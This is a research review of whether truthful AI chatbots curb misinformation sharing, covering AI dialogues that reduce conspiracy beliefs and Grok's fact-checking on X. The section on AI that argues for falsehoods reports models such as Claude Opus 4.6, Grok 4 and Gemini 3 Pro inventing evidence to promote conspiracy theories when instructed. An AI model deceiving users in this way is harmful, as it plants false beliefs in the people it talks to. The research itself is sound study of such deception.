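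The philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that outlandish stories can signal group membership because of that damage, since sharing them lowers the sharer's credibility with everyone outside the group. Suppose that posting a claim earns group approval worth 5 to any member. If the claim is absurd, outsiders will think less of whoever posts it. A committed member, who cares little about outsiders, counts that loss as 2, while a half-hearted member, who has friends and colleagues on the other side, counts it as 8. Only the committed member gains by posting, so the post is good evidence of commitment. If the claim is plausible, neither member loses standing with outsiders, so both would post it and the group would learn nothing about who is loyal.

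The theory depends on an audience that rewards such claims. The political scientist Elizabeth Connors asked people how a member of their party would answer questions about fraud in the 2020 election to impress other members, or to disappoint them. They thought answers that favoured their party would impress. Malka and Adelman reply that people would surely say the same about abortion or any other issue that divides the parties, so the result doesn't show whether anyone is insincere. It also doesn't show whether an absurd claim impresses people more than a sensible one.

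Two results from earlier experiments count against the theory as an account of ordinary sharers. In Marie and Petersen's last study, a friendly audience increased sharing much less for false stories that attacked the other party than for true stories that attacked nobody. If falsehoods signalled loyalty better, the increase should have been larger for the false stories, although the researchers didn't choose them for their absurdity. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, asking people about accuracy reduced sharing most for the least plausible headlines. Noticing that a headline is absurd should not deter someone who shares it for that reason. Such signalling may still matter among the most committed partisans, but surveys of the general public rarely reach many of them.

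### Chaos and defiance

Some people may share falsehoods without supporting any political side. Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux developed the idea of a "need for chaos", a wish to tear down the existing order. They trace it to people who crave status but feel shut out of society. In eight American studies, people with a stronger need for chaos were more willing to share hostile political rumours, even after the researchers allowed for partisanship. Littrell and colleagues later found that this need was more common among people who admitted sharing doubtful information.

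Someone like this can use a rumour about either party, and a chatbot that calls it false gives him no reason to stop. A loyal partisan can still show loyalty with a rumour that everyone recognises as false, but a rumour probably won't cause much chaos unless some people believe it. Truthful AI could therefore hinder someone who wants chaos by informing his readers. The size of this group is uncertain, because respondents who merely enjoy giving shocking answers would also score highly on the scale.

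Randy Stein and co-authors described a motive closer to defiance in 2025. In surveys about COVID-19 in eight countries, they found that people who saw taking precautions as backing down were more likely to endorse false claims about the pandemic. The researchers suggest that such people feel they win by standing behind a disproved claim, because it shows that their opponents can't push them around. But the belief could also come first, since someone who sincerely believes that the virus is a hoax has good reason to see wearing a mask as giving in.

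### Whether a correction could strengthen the signal

If absurd claims show loyalty because sharing them hurts a person's reputation with outsiders, a correction could make them a stronger sign of loyalty. Outsiders may put a false post down to an honest mistake before a fact-check appears, but that explanation is less plausible for anyone who keeps posting it afterwards.

Suppose a claim is plausible enough at first that both the committed and the half-hearted member post it. A fact-check then raises the downside of posting to 2 for the committed member and 8 for the half-hearted one, while the group's approval is still worth 5. The half-hearted member stops posting, so fewer people spread the claim, but each remaining post is better evidence of loyalty. If the group responds by raising the value of its approval to 9, the half-hearted member starts posting again. A correction therefore backfires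 only if the group's approval rises enough to outweigh the added downside.

The evidence on whether this happens is thin. Amy Kremer defended the picture of the girl in the boat after other users told her it wasn't real, but she may have done so from embarrassment or because she liked its message. Experiments by the sociologist Oliver Hahl and colleagues on why voters might support a candidate who lies openly are a closer parallel. Participants whose group had reason to think the political system illegitimate were more inclined to see such a candidate as authentic. This suggests that people can approve of an obvious falsehood while knowing it is false, though the speaker was a politician, not an ordinary user reposting a story.

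Reminding people of their loyalties may also make them more likely to endorse false claims. In a 2022 survey of 1,496 Republicans, those who first gave their opinions of Trump and the pandemic endorsed slightly more false claims, about 0.23 more on a five-point scale. But Graham and Yair found no such effect when they first asked Republicans whether electing Biden was the right decision. Neither question was a correction. Connors argues that constant discussion of how many Republicans believe in election fraud adds to the pressure on other Republicans to say that they believe it too. A widely shared fact-check could add to that pressure if readers concluded from it that everyone on their side accepts the claim.

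A better test would show members of a group the same false post with and without a correction, ask them how loyal the poster seems, and then see whether they become more willing to post it themselves. The effect should also depend on who sees the correction. A public correction could make the caravan story riskier to post and better evidence of the poster's loyalty. If a chatbot tells one person in private that the story is false, it has neither effect, because her friends and opponents don't see the correction.

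## What a truthful AI is, and how far it corrects false beliefs

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and co-authors, distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A truthful AI avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it internally "believes". An honest AI states only what it represents as true, but it can be mistaken. A chatbot that calls the caravan story false may be reporting what it represents as true, or it may give that answer only because its training rewarded it. If a model had learned about the 500 arrests from hundreds of copies of the hoax and had never come across a correction, it could be honest in repeating the story even though the story is false.

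Evans and co-authors build their proposal on truthfulness, which is easier for outsiders to check than honesty. Anyone can compare a chatbot's statement with the evidence, but showing that the chatbot lied would also require establishing what it internally represented as true. Since no AI system is right about everything, the paper proposes a more modest standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. A chatbot with web access would be negligent if it confirmed the caravan story, because a quick search turns up the Snopes page. If it repeated an official crime figure a week before the police revised it, its statement would be false but not negligent.

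AI developers may be able to meet stricter standards of truthfulness than people do. Social norms and laws against defamation, perjury and fraud catch only some human falsehoods. Evaluators can test an AI model on thousands of questions before its release, which is impossible with a person, and they can raise the standard as models improve. Evans and co-authors expected stricter standards to benefit public epistemics and the economy, and to reduce the risk of the worst outcomes from advanced AI.

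But somebody has to judge which statements are false, and *Truthful AI* warns that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. In an online discussion of the paper, one suggestion was to make the standards voluntary and let people choose between competing evaluators, and another was to have evaluators from the whole range of human beliefs. A sceptical reader thought this might divide the internet into camps, each with its own censors, though even that would be better than a single censor. The danger is greater for some claims than others. Evaluators with very different politics could agree that the police didn't arrest 500 caravan members with suicide vests, but they would struggle to agree on whether "migrants are dangerous" is false.

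Developers' published rules focus mainly on honesty. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec bar models by default from misleading users, whether by making deliberately false statements or by withholding information that would change a user's understanding. Both documents also call for models to be open about their uncertainty.

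All of these standards apply only to what the AI system says. If a man asks a chatbot whether the arrests took place, reads that they didn't, and posts the story anyway, the chatbot has still fully met the standard.

### Four routes

A truthful AI can therefore improve public epistemics only through its effect on people. It could do so by four routes:

- The sharer's belief: someone who believes the caravan story learns that it is false and doesn't post it.
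- The sharer's attention: someone is about to post the story without thinking, and a question about its accuracy makes her stop and think.
- The audience's belief: someone posts the story anyway, but readers who check it don't come to believe it.
- The social cost of sharing: a correction that other people can see makes the poster look careless or dishonest, so posting becomes less attractive.

The pessimist's second premise accounts only for the sharer's belief. A chatbot that answers questions in private can correct sharers and readers who think to ask, but it does little to reduce inattention or change the social consequences of sharing.

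### An illustration

The following numbers illustrate two ways of dividing 100 false shares and are not estimates. The first uses the proportions that Pennycook and colleagues found when participants rated each headline before deciding whether to share it. The second is invented to favor the pessimist's case.

| Of 100 false shares | Mix from the headline experiment | Pessimist's mix |
|---|---|---|
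| Confusion (the sharer believes the claim) | 33 | 10 |
| Inattention | 51 | 20 |
| Preference (the sharer would share it anyway) | 16 | 70 |
| Most that correcting beliefs can prevent | 33 | 10 |
| Prevented if one correction in five works | about 7 | 2 |

The last two rows come from a simple product. If *B* is the number of shares that come from false belief, the number that correction prevents is

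*B* × *r* × *w* × *s*,

where *r* is the fraction of these sharers whom a correction reaches, *w* is the fraction of those it convinces, and *s* is the fraction of the convinced who then decide not to share. The maximum of 33 assumes that all three are 1. If a correction reaches everyone but stops only one believer in five, it prevents 6.6 shares. If only half of the believers ever see it, it prevents 3.3. And *s* is surely below 1, since some people who believe a claim would share it whether or not it was true.

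Suppose 1,000 people see each of the 100 shares and 20% of them believe it, which makes 20,000 false beliefs. If readers can easily check the claim and only 15% believe it, the total falls by a quarter, to 15,000, with no reduction in sharing. To achieve the same result by persuading sharers, the AI would have to prevent 25 of the 100 shares, which it couldn't do under the pessimist's mix if it can only correct sharers' beliefs.

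The audience's belief matters equally in both columns, because readers can reject a story whatever the poster's motive. But a fall in belief from 20% to 15% is ambitious. If a correction convinces only one believer in five, belief falls to 16% even when every reader sees the correction, and most readers won't look for one.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Some of the best evidence on how often corrections work comes from conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought almost impossible to refute. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Each participant then had three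 rounds of conversation with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. For the treatment group, the researchers told the model to argue against the theory and gave it the participant's reasons for believing it. The control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. By the end, 27.4% of the treatment group were below the midpoint of the scale and so no longer leaned towards believing the theory, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points. The conversations also reduced belief in political theories, including the claim of fraud in the 2020 election, for which belief fell by 10.6 points.

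Participants in the first experiment rated their belief again after 10 days and after two months, and the researchers detected no rebound. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. Even if they had all gone back to their original beliefs, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points.

Costello and colleagues corrected the study in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and they still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original version, so the corrected ones may differ slightly.

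These participants were paid online survey takers. The researchers matched the first sample to the American population on age, gender, race and ethnicity, but its members may not be typical in their willingness to spend eight minutes arguing with a chatbot. Participants who trusted institutions and generative AI more changed their minds more. The effect was 5.8 points among participants who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, about a third of the average in the first experiment.

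However, when Costello and colleagues repeated the experiment with participants from a supplier known for less attentive respondents, belief still fell by 11 points, so the results don't depend on an unusually attentive sample. The main uncertainty is how many believers would start such a conversation without being paid, which is part of *r* in the formula above.

### What makes the conversations work

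The conversations might have succeeded because the AI seemed neutral, because it was polite, because it overwhelmed people with text, or because it had good evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time. Their first experiment, with 1,290 believers, produced these results:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
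|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's answers are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants are told to expect a debate | 11.9 |
| AI has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking someone who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims. The experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about six or seven points, more than half of the original effect, so it could have missed smaller differences between the other versions.

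A second experiment, with 903 believers, replaced the conversation with a single message that responded to the participant's reasons for their belief. Belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 after a conversation about an unrelated topic. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. This matters because few people outside the laboratory will hold a long debate with a chatbot, but many might read one paragraph.

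In the same experiment, 23% of those who began above the midpoint ended below it after a full conversation, and 17% did after the single message. The illustration's figure of one in five is therefore about what a good, personalised correction achieves with people who believe a conspiracy theory. Someone who has merely misjudged a headline probably holds the belief less firmly and should be easier to correct.

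Other experiments have tested whether people simply defer to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought the AI was a human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, another team told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was a person, and slowed the chatbot's replies to make the deception believable. They concluded that the chatbot works despite, rather than because of, being seen as an AI. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the method to some of the oldest and most persistent conspiracy theories.

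*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in which short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in new conspiracy theories in the immediate aftermath of the 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. In the first hours after an event, rumours spread quickly and few facts are available, which could make a chatbot less useful if it persuades mainly by citing facts. The researchers suggest that an AI without clear counterevidence might still point out how little evidence supports a theory, or encourage people to think critically about it.

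The results also bear on the view that people hold such beliefs out of loyalty. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, participants said whether friends and family shared their belief. Among the quarter who reported the most support, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group. Someone who only pretended to believe a theory to support her side would already think it was false, so she would learn little from evidence against it. These participants, or at least most of those who changed their answers, seem to have meant what they said.

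Williams's marketplace of rationalisations suggests that other suppliers would soon give people new reasons for their false beliefs. That could still happen, but participants in the 2024 study spent two months exposed to partisan media and friends who disagreed with the chatbot, and their average belief didn't recover.

### How long corrections last

The effects of ordinary fact-checks seem to fade much faster. Alexander Coppock and co-authors ran eight experiments with 17,629 participants during the 2020 American election, and measured beliefs again after a week and, for some claims, after more than two weeks. Their article originally reported that 66% of the effect remained at the first follow-up and 50% at the second. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to 48.9% and 34.3%, and the second is no longer statistically distinguishable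 from zero. Only one of the six claims in the second follow-up still showed a detectable effect, and that effect had barely faded.

These studies don't show that AI itself makes corrections last. Participants in the AI study named a theory they already believed, explained their reasons, and then read a reply to those reasons. People in the fact-checking experiments read short corrections of claims that the researchers had chosen, and many may never have thought about those claims before. A human expert with eight minutes and the right evidence might have an equally lasting effect. It's also unclear whether the effect of a short AI reply lasts any longer than that of an ordinary fact-check, because Costello and colleagues measured belief straight after the single message.

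How much durability matters depends on the route. Someone about to post the caravan story needs to remember the correction only while the story is circulating, which may be a few days. For a claim that returns at every election, like voter fraud, a correction that fades within two weeks will have to be repeated. The corrected fact-checking results also give little reason to expect changes in loyalty. Corrections moved people's feelings about the politicians and institutions involved by 0.8 points on a scale of warmth, and the effect on beliefs was about 13 times as large.

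### Whether people learn to check for themselves

People who have a chatbot correct their mistakes might learn to spot falsehoods, or they might stop trying. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long study of 67 people. In each session, participants judged whether headline-picture pairs were real or fake, discussed each pair with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, and judged it again. They then judged new pairs without help. Accuracy rose by 21% on average with the AI's help, but unaided accuracy on new pairs was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start.

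The 21% comes from favourable conditions. The researchers had tried the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and removed the six that it got wrong. Participants therefore discussed only items it had got right in that test, whereas real users would sometimes get bad advice.

The decline is worrying but uncertain. It appeared in the unaided judgments participants made right after talking to the AI, while those they made beforehand showed no significant change over the month. If people had lost a skill, both should have fallen. Participants may have put in less effort because they had just been relying on the AI, or they may have been tired by the end of a session. Each unaided test also had only four new items per person, so one unlucky guess lowered a person's score by 25 percentage points.

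If the decline is real, it affects people when they don't ask a chatbot. A reader who relies on one may be well informed about every story she checks but worse than before at noticing which stories need checking. Public epistemics includes knowing whom to trust, and trusting an accurate chatbot is often sensible. But that trust helps less when a story arrives in a family group chat and nobody thinks to doubt it.

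### AI that argues for falsehoods

The same ability to assemble evidence can mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A chatbot argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the rest. In most of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version raised and lowered belief by about as much. Participants thought the AI that promoted the theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information.

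So people respond to what looks like evidence, and they can't easily tell during a conversation whether it is real. The good results from *Just the Facts* therefore depend on the AI being truthful. Later corrections also worked here. When the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims, belief fell below its starting level.

Some of the clearest evidence that a truthfulness standard would favour true beliefs comes from an experiment in which researchers instructed the AI to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it made no real attempt to do so and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out accurate facts.

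The remaining 4.6 points show the limits of a rule against false statements. Under this instruction, only about 6% of the AI's checkable claims in support of a theory were clearly false, but the AI could still choose suggestive facts and leave out the context. A truthful AI could therefore mislead people, as with the list of real crimes by migrants, unless the standard also covers the overall impression its statements give.

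A final experiment tested four leading models of early 2026, since overtaken by newer ones. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro nearly always agreed to promote the theories, and between 41% and 89% of their supporting claims were false. GPT-5.2 tried to promote them in only 21% of conversations. It mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. A published commitment to honesty evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will behave honestly when its deployer instructs it to deceive people, but GPT-5.2's results suggest that developers can build models that resist such instructions.

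### From corrected beliefs to sharing

Most of this research measured only what people believe. *Just the Facts* used belief ratings, the month-long study used judgments of real and fake items, and Coppock and co-authors measured beliefs and political attitudes. The 2024 study also asked about intentions. According to MIT Sloan, participants said they were more likely to unfollow people who promote conspiracy theories and more willing to challenge such theories in conversation. These answers don't show whether participants would share fewer falsehoods themselves.

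In the experiment with the four newer models, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it publicly. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who said they would probably share a post opposing it rose by 22.2 points. Sharing intentions changed much less when the AI argued for the theory. Three of the models increased support for the theory in posts by 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant, even though the same conversations raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

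Among people whose AI argued against the theory, the correlation between the change in belief and the change in sharing was only 0.34, though the two should have moved together if belief drove sharing. Differences in how much people's beliefs changed therefore account for about 12% of the differences in how much their sharing changed, although errors in measuring both would make the connection look weaker than it is.

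More surprisingly, the AI's arguments against a theory made people less inclined to share it even when their belief in it hadn't fallen. Costello and colleagues suggest that people became more cautious about posting something that might be false, perhaps because it could harm their reputation. Of the four routes, the conversation may have affected the sharer's attention or the expected social cost as well as belief. That counts against the pessimist's second premise, because the AI apparently helped in ways other than correcting false beliefs.

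Participants wrote these mock posts minutes after a long conversation about whether the theory was true. The researchers argue that such intentions are a reasonable guide to real behaviour. They also argue that participants weren't just trying to please them, because then the AI that promoted the theory should have had a bigger effect on sharing too. But people may behave differently when they write a post than when they press a repost button, which is what users did in the accuracy-prompt experiment on Twitter.

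In a 2021 experiment on real Twitter accounts by David Rand and Gordon Pennycook's research team, people who had posted false political news shared more low-quality, partisan and toxic content after another user corrected them. A chatbot may not have the same effect, because a private conversation with it is very different from a public correction by a stranger. To find out, researchers would have to follow what people post after the conversation, as Buchanan and colleagues did when they checked their participants' retweets.

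Even then, the researchers would need different participants to test the pessimist's argument. The mock-post experiment admitted only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 out of 100. Someone who knew a theory was false would have rated it near zero and been excluded. The people who became more careful were unsure from the start, so they had a reason to hold back once someone pointed out the problems.

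## Asking an AI whether a post is true

Someone who sees the caravan story on X can reply to it with "@grok is this true?", and Grok will usually post an answer beneath the question. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar bot on X. Anyone who opens the thread can read these exchanges.

Few people ask an AI whether a post is true, and few see the answers. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from the spring of 2025 and found that the median answer had 44 views and no likes. Grok typically answered within three minutes, but people who wanted to verify a post typically asked about six hours after it appeared, when many others had already read it. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) found that between August and November 2025, half of Grok's answers had 20 views or fewer after two days, and more than a third of requests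 got no answer.

In the threads that Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected for *@GrokSet*, Grok's answers had 39 likes on average. That is far above the median of zero, which suggests that a small number of answers are very popular, although the two figures come from different samples.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views on X, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 answers. If each answer had the median 44 views, together they had about 14,000, or one for every 500 views of the video. Answers under such a popular post probably got more views than the median, but they would have needed many times more to reach most of the video's audience.

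The person who asks an AI whether a post is true is usually not the person who posted it. About 80% of the requests that Bobek and colleagues sampled were replies in existing threads, so they came mostly from readers who doubted a post, wanted to know more about it or hoped to discredit it. This makes the pessimist's first premise, about why people share falsehoods, much less important here. Of the four routes, a public answer works mainly by changing what the audience believes, though it can also change what the sharer believes when someone asks before reposting.

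### Questions about claims that are true

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek and colleagues classed 17.8% of requests to Grok as verification, and Mei and colleagues classed 21.7% as fact-checking. Their shares are higher presumably because they used broader definitions.

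Many of the other requests also concern politics. Migliarini and colleagues found that users often ask Grok to settle political arguments, including some that facts alone can't settle. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok chose Peter Obi. A rule against stating falsehoods gives little guidance on such questions.

When people ask an AI whether a post is true, the answer is often yes. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Grok rated 19,042 of the posts in their main sample true or false, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". By contrast, 8% of the verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true". Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, can't display notes confirming that a post is accurate.

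The gap probably has more to do with who chooses the claims than with who checks them. Fact-checkers mostly choose suspicious claims to investigate, whereas Grok answers whatever people ask. One organisation in the data, Wisconsin Watch, answers questions that readers send in, and 73.7% of its verdicts were "true".

The 51.4% figure relies on Grok's verdicts, so Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same posts. Where it could reach a conclusion, the Perplexity model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This agreement is reassuring, but two models that read the same websites can make the same mistakes.

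Public epistemics suffers when people reject true claims as well as when they accept false ones, so an AI can help by confirming that a post is true. On 28 February 2026, a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 160 children and five staff. Some people then claimed in posts that videos and pictures from the school came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited Factnameh's findings to users who asked whether the footage was real.

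### How often the bots are right

Renault and colleagues compared Grok's and Perplexity's ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. But the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so we can't conclude that Grok was wrong about the other 45.5%. Many posts mix fact with opinion or leave out context, and careful people rate them differently.

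The bots did somewhat worse than that human standard, but versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly, rather than through X, agreed with fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Wack and Warren report newer figures from a September 2026 version of the study, based on 188 posts that three professionals rated as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

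Chatbots do better on headlines with a clear answer. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking bots from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. The bots correctly labelled 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 91% of true ones, depending on the bot and the experiment. But all the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the bots were told to cite such sites where possible, so they could often look up the answer, which nobody can do for a rumour that is an hour old. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* concludes that a curated database of evidence is the most promising way to improve automated fact-checking, and warns that chatbots could do worse on breaking news than in tests on older claims.

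Readers also need a way to check the answer. Only 30% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren studied named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

### Wars and breaking news

The video of the destroyed airport supposedly showed Ben Gurion Airport in Tel Aviv. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of Grok's answers said that it did show damage there. Some answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, so what a reader learned depended partly on luck. Grok began to cite the note within about a minute of the note's first known sighting, and its answers improved, although some still called the footage real.

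The same pattern recurred in 2026. ASL19, which runs the fact-checker Factnameh, found that Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on the day before the American and Israeli attack on Iran and 214 times two days later. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned it 560 times in 17 languages. This count shows that Grok used professional fact-checks heavily, but it does not measure how often Grok's answers were right. ASL19 acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material.

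Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has looked for errors more systematically. From February 2026, its staff asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims the charity was checking, just before publishing its own articles and again afterwards. In five months, they found 39 major errors. Grok described a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as showing Tel Aviv under Iranian attack, and both Grok and a Gemini model described a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Several models gave correct answers once Full Fact's articles appeared, often citing them, but others repeated the mistake.

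Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. That is a reasonable point about current accuracy, but Google ran the retest after the fact-checks were online, so it doesn't show how Gemini would have answered in the first few hours.

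A chatbot that relies on other people's investigations is least reliable before anyone has investigated, which is also when rumours spread fastest. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving news. He also helped to build a public tracker of the posts that people ask Grok about most, because a post that attracts many requests may contain viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. About half of the posts that people question may be true, so the tracker is better for helping fact-checkers choose what to investigate than for warning readers about false posts.

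### Whether readers accept the answers

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment, with a discouraging result, on fact-checks written by ChatGPT. Participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true, and either judged their accuracy or said whether they would share them. One group saw ChatGPT's verdicts, another could choose whether to see them, a third saw human fact-checks, and a fourth saw no fact-checks.

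ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make participants better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. This harm could happen often, because ChatGPT labelled only 15% of the true headlines "true", as He and colleagues point out.

He and colleagues tested much more accurate bots on 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in a headline from 1 to 5, discussed it with a bot, and rated it again. In the first of two experiments, trust changed as follows:

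| | Bot was right | Bot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| False headlines | −0.78 | +0.45 |

People followed wrong verdicts on true headlines about as readily as right ones. Suppose that a bot always answers "true" or "false" and is right about a proportion *a* of true headlines. The average change in trust in those headlines is then

0.93*a* − 0.96(1 − *a*).

The average change in trust in true headlines is positive only if the bot's accuracy, *a*, is above about 51%. A bot that is right 85% of the time raises trust in true headlines by about 0.65 points on average, while one that is right 40% of the time lowers it by about 0.2. The formula doesn't fit the 2024 experiment exactly, because ChatGPT could also answer "unsure", but it shows why a more accurate bot could reverse the result.

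The new experiments have weaknesses. Everyone had to use a bot, and no comparison group rated the headlines twice without one, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the headline again or from guessing what the researchers wanted. The researchers also measured trust, not sharing. But in a preregistered experiment on 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues also found that fact-checks from the bots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

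### Asking in order to win an argument

People may tag Grok to get support rather than information. Mei and colleagues list "advocate" among Grok's roles on X, alongside "truth arbiter" and "adversary". In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 12.5% of requests were attempts to debate. The proportion was 18.6% among people who had used Grok more than once and 10.3% among those who had used it only once. Even among posts with phrases such as "is this true", Wack and Warren classed 24.4% as rhetorical or not really asking for verification.

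The other three quarters or so looked sincere. Renault and colleagues also found that Republicans, like Democrats, were more likely to request fact-checks of posts by Republicans. That would be surprising if people asked only to embarrass their opponents. Republicans may have wanted confirmation of something they liked, or may have seen more posts from their own side.

The answer doesn't depend on why someone asks. The man who posted the airport video insisted it was real, challenged other users to check it with Grok, and tagged Grok himself. Grok contradicted him publicly, so anyone reading the thread could learn from the answer, even though he had presumably hoped for a different one.

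Someone determined to win an argument can still ask several bots and use the answer they prefer. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated and gave opposite verdicts on 13.6%, or about one in seven. Rewording the question can also change the answer. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes an argument over a post comparing the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. First Grok and then Perplexity supported the post. Another user reworded the question and got a different answer from Perplexity, and a third gave it more context and learned that the comparison might be misleading. In that case, arguing through the bots revealed a problem that the first answers didn't mention. But it took several people who kept asking, and someone who read only the first answer would not have learned of the problem.

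Using a bot might also make disagreement less unpleasant. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that went through Grok. Within a day, 36 of the self-written corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, compared with none of the Grok corrections. If that difference is real, people who now stay silent for fear of abuse might start challenging falsehoods.

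The comparison isn't fair, however. The Grok group included people who had only asked whether a claim was true, which is milder than telling a stranger he is wrong. The study also included only corrections that had received a reply. Grok's own answer may have counted as that reply, whereas a correction without Grok needed a reply from another user. Some of the 50 Grok corrections may therefore have escaped attack because hardly anyone saw them.

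### Choosing the bot that suits one's side

Republicans and Democrats have already begun to use different bots. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. The same tendency appeared in the second experiment by He and colleagues, where participants could choose between a bot that drew on left-leaning news outlets and one that drew on right-leaning outlets. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, and among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one.

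So far, each side's bot mostly hasn't told users what they want to hear, which would defeat the purpose of fact-checking. Both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so a Republican who chooses Grok still gets unwelcome answers. He and colleagues told their right-leaning bot to adopt a right-wing perspective and limited its news sources to outlets such as Breitbart and Newsmax, but it still labelled at least 85% of false headlines correctly.

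People also accepted corrections from the other side's bot. In the first experiment, where everyone used both bots, trust in false headlines fell about as much whether or not participants thought the bot shared their politics. The bot's politics mattered mainly for true headlines that didn't suit the participant's politics, which gained less trust when the bot also seemed politically distant.

People may accept a fact-check less readily from a familiar brand than from an unfamiliar research bot. When Renault and colleagues told participants that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to it. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Grok's answers on X always appear under its name, so the result with the name shown is the better guide to how people respond there.

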